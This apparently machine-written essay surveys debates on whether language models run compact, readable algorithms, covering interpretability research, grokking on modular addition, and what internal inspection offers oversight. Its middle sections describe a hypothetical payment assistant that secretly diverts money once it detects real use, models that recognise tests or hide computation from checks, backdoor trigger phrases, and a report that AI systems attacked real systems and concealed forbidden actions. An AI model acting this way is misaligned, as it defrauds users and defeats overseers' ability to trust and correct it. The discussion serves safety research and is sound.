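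This reply works well for recalling birthdays or adding numbers, where the line between fact and procedure is clear. It works less well for skills that people can't reduce to rules. English speakers say "strong tea" but "powerful computer", and a model might store each such preference separately. It's unclear whether such a preference is a fact or part of the procedure for writing English. If a model detects sarcasm by combining millions of similar preferences, the code that looks them up may be short, but almost everything worth knowing is in the preferences themselves. Hinton's pedestrian example is probably similar.

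A single stored item can also matter for safety. Suppose someone has trained a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in its instructions. The phrase takes up very few bits, and a researcher who understood only the general retrieval procedure would miss it. To find it, the researcher would need a way to search the model's contents, which a short summary can't provide.

### Solutions that happen to work

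The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram has a different reason for doubt. He thinks training may select a computation simply because it gives the right results, and that there may be no shorter account of why it does. His argument rests on *computational irreducibility*. A process is computationally irreducible if finding its outcome takes nearly as much work as carrying out every step.

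In his 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram trained systems simple enough to draw in full. One is a row of cells, each in one of three colours. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so the rule is a table with 27 entries. Wolfram wanted a rule under which a pattern that starts from one coloured cell dies out after exactly 40 steps. He began with a blank rule, changed one entry at random, discarded the change if it moved the pattern's lifetime further from 40, and repeated this many times. The method succeeded, and different runs found different rules. None seemed to use a clear mechanical procedure, such as counting to 40.

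In another experiment, every cell could use either of two rules at each step, and the goal was a lifetime of 50 steps. A person can solve this by using the second rule at one well-chosen place. Random changes usually produced a complicated arrangement instead. So a training method can miss a readable solution even when one exists.

Wolfram compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. If someone asks why the wall has a certain pattern, the only answer is that those stones were there and fitted together. He concludes that people can't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does. He also thinks forcing such systems to be understandable would make them much less powerful.

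The toy examples are less damaging to the existence claim than they first appear. A table with 27 entries is a short program that anyone can run with pencil and paper. People lack an explanation of why the pattern dies at step 40, which is a failure of readability. Even an irreducible procedure can still be readable. SHA-256, a standard function for computing digital fingerprints of files, has a public specification that a student can follow, yet nobody knows how to predict its output without carrying out the steps.

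The goals also differ from those of a language model. A pattern that must last 40 steps has only one starting point, so any rule that happens to stop on time is a perfect solution and never has to generalise. A model that adds ten-digit numbers correctly is far less likely to arise by this kind of accident, because it must also work on pairs it never saw in training. Wolfram himself says that when a task requires a particular irreducible computation, as some mathematics does, a system has to do something close to that computation rather than just any irreducible one. He expects machine learning usually to fail at this.

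Some of his experiments are closer to ordinary machine learning. He trained one system to compute a function from examples, and after 50,000 random changes it came close to the right answers, but he again could not identify a mechanism. He judges this mainly from diagrams, and he expects but does not prove that the processes are irreducible. A complicated diagram is weak evidence that no readable algorithm exists, because neurons that jointly represent several features would also look meaningless one at a time. He also used tiny systems and trained most of them by random mutation, whereas language models are trained by gradient descent.

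Wolfram also says that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, where simple laws hold even though most of the detail is unpredictable. For example, the molecules in a gas move in complicated ways, but the gas as a whole flows smoothly. Interpretability research can be seen as a search for such pockets in language models. Wolfram considers it unclear whether people could learn anything from these pockets about how a model processes information.

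### One picture from two networks

Wolfram's systems show that training can miss a simple solution, but they are not much like neural networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison between two neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position, given as two coordinates and the distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running a network on every position produces the whole picture, which is also a complete record of the network's behaviour. The researchers can draw each neuron's output as a picture in the same way.

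The first network draws a skull and comes from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by selection. Users saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked, and the program altered the networks that produced those images to make the next generation. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into layers without changing its computation. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The second network's picture looks identical to the first's.

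The networks differ greatly inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape and to features like the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides don't become symmetric until the final layer. When the researchers varied one weight at a time, changing some weights in the evolved network opened the mouth or made the skull wink, while changing weights in the trained network produced only meaningless distortions.

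Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network represents one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because pieces that should be independent interfere with one another. They hypothesise that training toward a fixed objective tends to produce this kind of organisation. If this holds for language models, a model might add numbers with dozens of partial methods, each used in different contexts. Researchers who found one of them would have explained only a small part of the model's arithmetic.

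Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network contains tidy features that no single neuron displays. They examined combinations of neurons, using principal component analysis, and moved the weights in random directions. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways and the trained one did not. This makes it unlikely that a simple change of basis would reveal order in the trained network. It doesn't fully exclude superposition, because principal component analysis can't find more features than there are neurons.

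The difference may come from the order in which the networks learned. Picbreeder's users found a symmetric pattern between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited the symmetry. Gradient descent optimized for the skull from the start. Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm worked toward fixed target pictures without human choices and produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target, and not gradient descent alone, causes the disorder. Language models are also trained toward a fixed objective, and they are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time instead of one before the other.

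There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to language models. The skull network trains on every input it will receive, so a shared rule for the skull's two matching sides would not improve its output. A language model constantly processes new sentences, and shared rules help it predict them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might learn symmetry once and reuse it, but they haven't run that experiment. They also acknowledge that features of modern architectures may reduce fracture, and that a network might reorganise itself late in training. Both of their networks are also very small.

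Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but each time it gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They infer that the model used different algorithms for stationery and animals, but it's also possible that one adding procedure sometimes received the wrong numbers. GPT-4 answers both questions correctly, and the researchers accept that this could mean either that the methods merged or that training covered more cases with separate methods. Their skull experiment shows why outputs can't show which algorithms a model uses. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace numbers at chosen positions in a sequence but made mistakes with words in a sentence, and this result is ambiguous in the same way. Studies of what happens inside a model would be better evidence.

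Progress toward a larger test has been slow because nobody has a general method for creating networks with unified representations. Without one, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses a hand-built network for a simple symmetry and Picbreeder networks for more complex pictures. It examines whether unified networks lose less of what they have learned when trained on something new.

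The skull comparison shows that two networks can give the same output for every possible input while only one has an organisation that people can easily describe. So good performance, even on an exhaustive test, can't prove that a model contains a tidy algorithm. The comparison doesn't show how often training produces disorder in large language models, which is an empirical question.

### Complex systems and the record so far

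Hendrycks and Hiscott combine their argument about length with a broader one about complex systems, which have huge numbers of parts joined by many weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following each molecule, and psychologists rarely explain a thought neuron by neuron. People can't fully explain their own choices either. A driver may pick one parking space over the next because of many small influences rather than a single reason. Hendrycks and Hiscott think advanced AI models are complex in the same way, and that researchers have merely assumed that the models' reasoning consists of steps people can grasp.

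They support this with a list of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

- Feature visualisations, introduced in 2015, seemed to show what single neurons in image classifiers detect. Many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a decision. A 2020 paper found that some maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values, so the maps revealed little about what the model had learned.
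- In 2021, researchers found a pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT. With a different dataset, the pattern vanished.
- In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performs one task. The components they found worked less well after a slight change to the task's format.
- In March 2025, DeepMind researchers gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

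This record is a good reason to distrust simple explanations of single neurons, but it is weaker evidence about whether algorithms exist. Saliency maps and feature visualisations aren't designed to recover a procedure, so their failures are little evidence about whether there is one. The Chinchilla result is more relevant, because it suggests that a circuit found on one version of a task may be only part of the mechanism. The list also leaves out successes such as the induction head. A fair estimate of the field's record would have to count both successes and failures, and compare results on tasks of similar difficulty.

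Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying models from the top down. In *representation engineering*, researchers start with a property such as honesty, look for a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to it, and then strengthen or weaken that pattern. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using the method to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks. They also note that models often keep much of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, and they take this as evidence that the organisation of the whole matters more than any one component.

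Defenders of mechanistic interpretability can accept much of this. They don't have to describe a model weight by weight, just as a programmer doesn't explain software by tracing electrons. The account of induction heads, for example, describes two heads and the information that passes between them. A living body is also a complex system, but people can explain how the heart pumps blood. And a model that still works after losing a layer may have backup components, each of which could be understandable.

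The weather comparison works because pressure, temperature and wind follow fairly simple equations of their own, so a forecaster who knows them can ignore individual molecules. The main disagreement is whether language models have variables like these, which determine the model's later states without much further detail. If they do, the rules connecting those variables would be a readable algorithm, and the top-down and bottom-up researchers would be looking for the same thing. If they don't, researchers may still be able to measure and adjust honesty, but they won't know what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. The worry about rare cases also applies, because a single direction for honesty is an even coarser summary of a model than a circuit.

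### The difficulty of finding a circuit

Even if a small circuit exists, finding it may take too long. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines how the time needed to answer formally defined questions about circuits grows with the size of the network. It considers networks made only of MLP layers.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network with 1,000 neurons contains a set of 20 that gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. Testing one set is quick, but there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets, so the researcher needs a method that avoids trying them all. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many problems of this general kind are NP-hard or harder. An efficient method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem could also be used to solve thousands of other problems efficiently. Nobody has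 found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Many of the problems Adolfi and colleagues study remain hard even when the network has few layers, or when the researcher will accept an approximate answer with a guaranteed accuracy.

Less ambitious questions can be much easier to answer. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the network's output changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit gives the right output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that output. This takes at most 1,000 tests. The circuit may be far larger than necessary, but the researcher could still use it to decide where to look. Adolfi and colleagues prove that some less ambitious problems are tractable and still useful.

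The hardness results assume that a method must work for every possible network, including networks whose weights encode a difficult logic puzzle. Nobody knows whether trained language models are that hard to analyze. Finding the best weights for even a small neural network is also NP-hard in general, yet gradient descent regularly finds good ones. The proofs therefore don't show that finding circuits in real models is infeasible, nor do they establish whether those models contain small circuits.

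Unless every problem in NP has an efficient solution, no fast tool can guarantee that it will find the smallest circuit in every network, so a small circuit may be present even if a tool finds none. This matters most if a model's training has somehow hidden its computation, since average results on ordinary models would then be a poor guide. Tools can still offer narrower guarantees. For example, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) develops automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees, which others have described as a method for vision models.

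### Explanations that change with the wording

Circuits in the original network are so hard to find and read that many researchers study a simpler stand-in for part of the model, such as a sparse autoencoder or a *transcoder*, which imitates an MLP using a few active features at a time. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines how closely such stand-ins match the model on reworded inputs. Despite its title, the paper doesn't prove that interpretability is impossible or computationally hard.

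They first compared the 20 most active features in five small open models before and after rewording a sentence. GPT-2's sparse autoencoder had the lowest overlap in the study. In its worst layer, it kept the equivalent of eight or nine features when one word was replaced with a synonym, and about two when another language model rephrased the sentence. The other stand-ins, also in their worst layers, kept roughly 11 to 16 features after a one-word change and 4 to 11 after rephrasing.

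One example is a request to explain how to culture a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight most active features for the word "culture" concerned biology. Ladner and Althoff searched a region of activations around reworded versions of the request and found a point where all four had dropped out of the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on those features might have let the request through. But the search could blend the activations of several versions, so this point may not correspond to any real sentence.

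For all activations within a given range around an input, their algorithm can compute a proven bound on how much any number in the stand-in's output differs from the model's. The bound may be larger than the true maximum. Computing the smallest possible bound is generally infeasible, but computing this looser one took a median of 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. It applies to one layer at a time, because the method can't yet verify a whole language model.

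On GPT-2, the error grew in later layers, where Ladner and Althoff consider it arguably too large for meaningful interpretation. Retraining one of the sparse autoencoders with the bound in mind reduced the certified error by about 90%, but only two or three of its top 20 features were guaranteed to survive rewording. Ladner and Althoff attribute this largely to GPT-2, whose next-token prediction changed after 21% of the one-word replacements. If they are right, an auditor using even a perfect stand-in would see different features for two sentences with the same meaning, because the model processes the sentences differently.

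## Why oversight might need the algorithm, and why less might do

Explanations that are hard to find and change with the wording are worth seeking only if overseers can't learn enough by testing a model's behaviour. Researchers who want to study a model's internals usually argue that behaviour can't show whether the model is honest or only acts honestly when someone is checking.

### From behaviour to internals

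Suppose a company is choosing between two AI assistants to handle its payments. The first pays only genuine invoices. The second does the same until it sees evidence that it controls a real bank account, and then starts sending money elsewhere. The company tries both on 10,000 invented invoices, and neither makes a mistake. The argument for examining their computation has four steps:

1. Testers can try only finitely many inputs, and a capable model may be able to tell a test from real use.
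2. Two models can therefore give identical results on every test even though one of them will misbehave later.
3. Since the two would respond differently to some input, their computations must differ.
4. An account of those computations could show which model is which.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, compares judging a model's honesty from its behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The answer may be informative, but it can't be relied on.

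If real invoices resembled the invented ones, passing 10,000 tests would let the company be 95% confident that the assistant fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000. That condition fails for the second assistant, which waits for something the tests lack. Much therefore depends on whether testers can make tests look real. In this example, they could connect the assistant to a real account with a small balance. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) suggests other tricks, such as editing a model's written reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded that it isn't being tested, or putting the same questions to many copies that can't coordinate their answers. But realistic tests are hard to make. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, points out that models can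 recognise text written by other models, which rules out most easy methods. Testers also can't fake some signals, such as a bank's digital signature, so an assistant that waits for a message signed by a bank will never see one in a test unless the bank helps.

The company may not need to know which assistant is honest. If a person has to approve every transfer to a new account, the dishonest one can do little harm. Research on *AI control* develops such safeguards, which should work even if an AI tries to get around them. As one reply to Nanda's post explains, this research mostly relies on showing what an AI can't do, so it doesn't require knowing the AI's aims.

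If the assistants would respond differently to the same input, something in their weights must differ, but the difference may not look like a plan to steal. The second assistant might form its plan only when it first sees a real account. Until then, it would have no deceptive thought, only a tendency spread over many weights. Readers of Nanda's post raise further problems. A model might take control from people because it has concluded that this is good for them, and a search for malice would miss that motive. A model that keeps learning after release could also change until an earlier analysis no longer describes it, although the developer could repeat the analysis.

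The last step assumes that a model can't easily make its internal computation look innocent. Nanda once accepted the argument and still calls it simple and compelling, but he now thinks it applies an "isolated demand for rigor". In his view, its proponents treat the flaws of behavioural testing as fatal and overlook equally deep flaws in interpretability, such as superposition and the errors of its best tools.

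Training can make these flaws worse. If a developer rewards a model for passing an internal check, the model may learn to do the same computation in a form that the check misses. Amodei therefore wants developers to treat interpretability like a test set, the examples kept out of training to measure fairly what a model has learned. He advises against training production models on interpretability results or consulting the results too often when deciding how to change a training run. Using a check only to select models is risky too. Suppose nine in ten training runs produce a deceptive model, and a check catches 80% of these with no false alarms. A developer who repeats the run until a model passes will end up with a deceptive one 64% of the time.

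### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

Researchers have to understand more of a model to show that it lacks a mechanism than to show that it has one. They can show that the second assistant contains a mechanism for diverting payments by finding it, predicting an input that triggers it, and confirming that the thefts stop when they remove it. This lets them ignore most of the network, but to show that the first assistant contains no such mechanism, they have to rule one out everywhere.

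Nanda asks how much understanding that would take: "90%? 99%? 99.99%?" If researchers understand all but 0.01% of a trillion parameters, 100 million remain. By Morris and colleagues' measure, those could still hold the text of about 600 books, and an instruction to divert payments takes one sentence. Measuring understanding by the share of performance explained has the same problem. A mechanism that acts on one input in a million hardly changes a model's average loss, so an explanation could account for 99.99% of the performance and omit that mechanism.

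Even a readable account of every part of a model might not be enough for oversight. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI start-up Goodfire, reported that most of the neurons he had examined in language models have one main meaning. In the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Nanda worries that a guarantee would still be hard to give. A neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that recognises socks.

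To get round this problem, one reader of Nanda's post proposes that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Someone objects in reply that hidden behaviour might survive. In a sparse autoencoder, for example, the exact strengths of the features may carry information that their labels omit. The parts that researchers keep could also do something unexpected together, even if each makes sense alone.

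Even finding a feature for deceit does not prove that the model itself is deceiving someone, because the feature may be active when the model is reading a spy novel. But overseers often don't need proof that a model is not deceptive. If 10% of models are deceptive, and a check catches 90% of those with no false alarms, a model that passes has only about a 1% chance of being deceptive. However, measuring that 90% requires a collection of models known to be deceptive. Researchers can train some on purpose, but a model that learned to deceive on its own may work differently.

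Another reader thinks overseers might need even less. This reader expects a capable model whose aims are nearly right to either help people correct the remaining errors or pretend there are none. Researchers would then only have to tell a high level of deception from a low one. This would make the task much easier, but only if few models fall in between.

### The ambitious view

Amodei wants a "brain scan" for AI models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In April 2025 he said Anthropic's goal was to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He worried that this might be too slow, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or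 2027.

Detecting most problems is much easier than ruling out every one, so Anthropic's goal doesn't require a complete account of a model. Some of Amodei's other hopes come closer to requiring one. He suggests that developers who could look inside a model might systematically block all jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to break its rules. To know they had blocked them all, developers would need to know every way the model can fail.

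Amodei also expects interpretability to settle a dispute over whether models deceive or seek power. When he wrote, he saw no solid evidence that they do so in realistic conditions, only theoretical arguments that some people found thoroughly convincing and others laughable. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence. The first person to reply to Nanda's post doubts that evidence from model internals would convince many people. Jack Lindsey (2026) has since written in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People no longer need interpretability to believe that such things happen, but investigators still have to work out why.

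In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defends the larger aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. He compares behavioural experiments to print statements, which display a value while a program runs. Each one shows only a fragment, and several fragments can suggest a wrong theory. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which can stop the program and show its state, often discovers several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao thinks understanding a model's mechanisms would help in the same way when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example that the model is scheming (secretly working against its operators) and that it isn't.

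Gao also argues that people can't trust a safety method for long if they don't know why it works. Someone who repairs software by changing settings until it runs can't tell which update will break it again. He expects advanced AI to look very different from current models, and says many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point. Developers who understand a method have a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

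Gao admits that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but he thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. They can write an explanation of when each feature is active, predict the activations from the explanation alone, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real activations. If the explanations are right, the model should work as well as before. They can also test a proposed circuit by *causal scrubbing*, which means replacing activations in ways that should not change the model's performance if the circuit is right. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room for measurable progress. It also means that nobody is close to an account that could rule a mechanism out.

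A commenter on Gao's post thinks the goal is unattainable, because a capable model has learned far more detail than a person can keep in mind. Looking up only the details that bear on one question doesn't solve this, since the answer is certain only if nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. The commenter adds that if researchers settle for answers that are just more robust than those from other methods, it is unclear why the project is ambitious.

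Gao could accept most of this. He grants that full understanding may be impossible, and a debugger that shows half of a program is still useful. Another commenter defends the ambitious aim by arguing that developers who optimise against a warning signal without understanding it make the model more likely to hide what triggers it, whereas developers who understood the cause could correct it directly. But once the goal is a better partial account, the case for the ambitious programme depends on how much it offers compared with less demanding methods.

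### Two laboratories change direction

Gao wrote four days after the DeepMind team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with significant error, and the team sees no sign that this will go away. When researchers remove one component, others may compensate, which is called *self-repair*, so an important component can look unimportant. Most existing techniques work poorly on large models that reason at length and act through tools, which are the systems that now matter most. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviours that safety researchers had long worried about, such as recognising when someone is testing them, and researchers could now study these directly.

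The team wants each project to serve a *North Star*, a goal that would help artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. Researchers can't yet study the systems that concern them most, so they measure progress towards the goal with a *proxy task* on today's models. For example, if the North Star is to identify hidden goals in future systems, one group might train a model to have a hidden goal, and a second group that doesn't know the goal could try to find it. Researchers start with the simplest methods, such as reading the model's written reasoning, and use complicated ones only when those fail.

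This approach grew partly out of the team's regret about its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team had measured its progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations from a few features. It found that a better score didn't show what the autoencoders were good for, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before an auditor could rely on the result. The team now wants to judge even ambitious reverse engineering by its results on tasks, whereas Gao would measure how completely an explanation reproduces the model.

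Pragmatic methods are better suited to finding a mechanism than to ruling one out. The DeepMind team is willing to ignore the long tail of heuristics that Nanda expects in models, or to limit its effects. That is reasonable for explaining something a model did, but less reassuring when the danger is a rare trigger, which could be anywhere in the tail.

A proxy task can also mislead, because a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it (Goodhart's law). The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways their proxies could fail. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly endorses the change of direction, singles out this danger as one that affects the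 whole approach.

Other critics object to planning research around its uses. One commenter asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. The team replies that the objection might be right, and its own members disagree about how much basic science to do. It claims only that an additional researcher will usually do more good working on a task tied to safety, partly because many researchers already prefer work that satisfies their curiosity. The team also assumes that people want results within about ten years, and it particularly values work that would be useful if AGI arrives in two to five years. It answers the charge that it is giving up by saying that in a strict sense it may be, but only on complete reverse engineering.

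Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. For years it had mainly tried to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

His reasons partly conflict with DeepMind's. The DeepMind team had been pleasantly surprised by how much people can learn without examining internals, especially from a model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*. Lindsey is concerned that the chain of thought is becoming less informative, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. This makes monitors that read activations more urgent. His team also has to investigate specific cases of misbehaviour, which often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A known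 incident must have a cause, so a partial account may be enough to find it.

Understanding models is still a goal for Anthropic's team, but complete decomposition is no longer its main method. The team still does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training, and it has begun to describe their thinking at different levels of abstraction.

Neither team concludes that models lack algorithms, and the DeepMind team says it can't rule out achieving more ambitious goals with time and investment. Their decisions show what experienced researchers expect to be useful soon, which is some evidence against the scale claim but very little against the existence claim.

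### Several imperfect layers

In a May 2025 post, Nanda writes that he doesn't expect current lines of research, in interpretability or elsewhere, to produce highly reliable ways of checking a superintelligence. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. One reason is that people can rarely be very confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations. Another is that they can't easily work out how a much smarter system would evade their plans. In an interview on the race to read AI minds, he says he no longer thinks interpretability can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but he doesn't think anything else can either.

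He first presented the post as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception. He later added a correction, because Amodei had not explicitly claimed that. Amodei calls interpretability one tool among several.

Nanda recommends combining several imperfect methods. How much this helps depends on whether they fail in different cases. If three checks each catch 90% of deceptive models and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 99.9%. But they are hardly better than one check if a model that recognises tests can fool all three. Interpretability can therefore be worth adding even if it is no more accurate than a behavioural test. It can also make behavioural tests more informative, as when Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested.

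Nanda is most hopeful about systems that are already dangerous but not yet superintelligent, since he expects them to be far easier to check. Even for these, interpretability is probably not his first choice, and he considers chain-of-thought monitoring an easier gain. Lindsey's concern that models may reason without writing it down weakens the case for preferring monitoring. In the first reply to Nanda's post, a commenter had already warned that the systems most in need of control might reason in a form that people can't observe.

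A more sceptical essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that other methods would probably work better for anything people want to do with interpretability, especially counteracting deceptive models. If so, there would be little reason to spend effort on an interpretability layer. But Nanda's case for one can still hold even if other methods are more accurate, as long as interpretability catches some models that those methods miss.

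Nanda is also the first author of DeepMind's post. His two positions are compatible, since he can doubt that any method will reach 99.9% and still choose projects by their results on proxy tasks. Gao's aim also fits the portfolio, as a long-term bet that some researchers make while others build the layers available now.

### What would change their minds

Anthropic will have missed its goal if auditors at the end of 2027 still fail to find most of the problems that colleagues have deliberately planted in models, although Amodei's longer-term forecast runs to between 2030 and 2035. Gao doesn't name a result that would make him give up, but judging by his own measures, he would have much less reason for optimism if explanations of even small models still scored near zero on strict tests after years of work. His argument about future AI would also weaken if simple methods kept working through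 several generations of models without anyone understanding why.

The DeepMind team says it would be delighted if reverse engineering produced a complex method that verifiably worked on an important proxy task, so it prefers simple methods only as long as they do as well as complicated ones. It also accepts that people who are confident that AGI is far away, or that it will be very different from language models, have less reason to share its urgency. If success on proxy tasks repeatedly failed to carry over to newer models, that would be evidence against the approach itself. Anthropic's team would have one less reason to read activations if overseers could again trust models' written reasoning.

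Nanda gives the most specific prediction. In a reply to a reader, he says he would be shocked if probes could reach more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. He is less sure about the distant future, because a major change in how people train or interpret language models could prove him wrong. Large numbers of AI systems working on interpretability could too, and he doesn't feel able to predict their effects.

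## Evidence on whether trained networks compute by compact algorithms

Researchers need to know what kind of computation training produces, whether they want a complete account of a model or a useful partial one. The clearest evidence that training can produce a compact algorithm comes from a tiny transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 50 and 80 sum to 130, which gives 17. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes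 through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

By studying the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method. It treats each number as an angle and uses several *frequencies*, which are whole numbers k that set how far one step turns the dial. With wₖ = 2πk/113, the method is as follows:

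1. The embedding table supplies cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa), cos(wₖb) and sin(wₖb) for the inputs a and b.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the angle of the sum, using the identities cos(wₖ(a+b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb) and sin(wₖ(a+b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb).
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(wₖ(a+b−c)) = cos(wₖ(a+b))cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a+b))sin(wₖc). This is only a weighted sum, because cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc) are fixed numbers that the weights can store.
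4. The network adds these cosines over all its frequencies to get a score for c, and the answer with the highest score wins.

At k = 1, each step turns the dial by 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, so 50 is at 159.3 degrees and 80 is at 254.9. Their sum is 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the position of 17. The cosine for c = 17 is exactly 1, because a + b − c is 113 and the angle is a full turn. But the cosine for c = 18 is 0.9985, so a slight error in the activations could change the answer.

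A different single frequency wouldn't help. At k = 52, one step turns the dial by almost half a circle, which separates 17 from 18 very well, but 67 now gets 0.9985. Because 113 is prime, every frequency has near misses of this kind, and they fall on different answers. Adding several frequencies therefore leaves only the correct answer with a high score from all of them. This network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the scores for 50 + 80 are:

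| Frequency k | c = 17 | c = 18 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 2.6 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, which tie at 2.6. To get the same margin from k = 1 alone, the network would have to multiply its scores by more than 1,500.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by replacing parts of the network with what the algorithm predicts. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with that sum lowered the loss on the test pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with one frequency accounts for over 85% of the variance. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy.

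Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73). The algorithm therefore accounts for nearly all of the network's success, and most of what it leaves out is noise.

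The network has about 227,000 weights, whereas the algorithm takes four short steps and a handful of constants. At Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per weight, the network could have stored the whole table of answers about nine times over, so lack of space did not force it to find a rule. This strongly supports the existence claim on one task, but getting the evidence took a lot of manual work, and some similar networks learn a different algorithm.

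### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, but researchers disagree about how the models add. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a split between studies that find heuristics or pattern recognition and studies that find more structured mechanisms, such as separate pathways for different digits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found evidence of a compact algorithm, something close to the circular method, in three models with six to eight billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. On all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, the models were correct 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time, respectively. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe each model's representation of a number with nine quantities, which are the number itself and the sine and cosine of four angles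 that complete a turn each time the number increases by 2, 5, 10 or 100. They call this representation a generalised helix, because a circle stretched along a line makes a helix.

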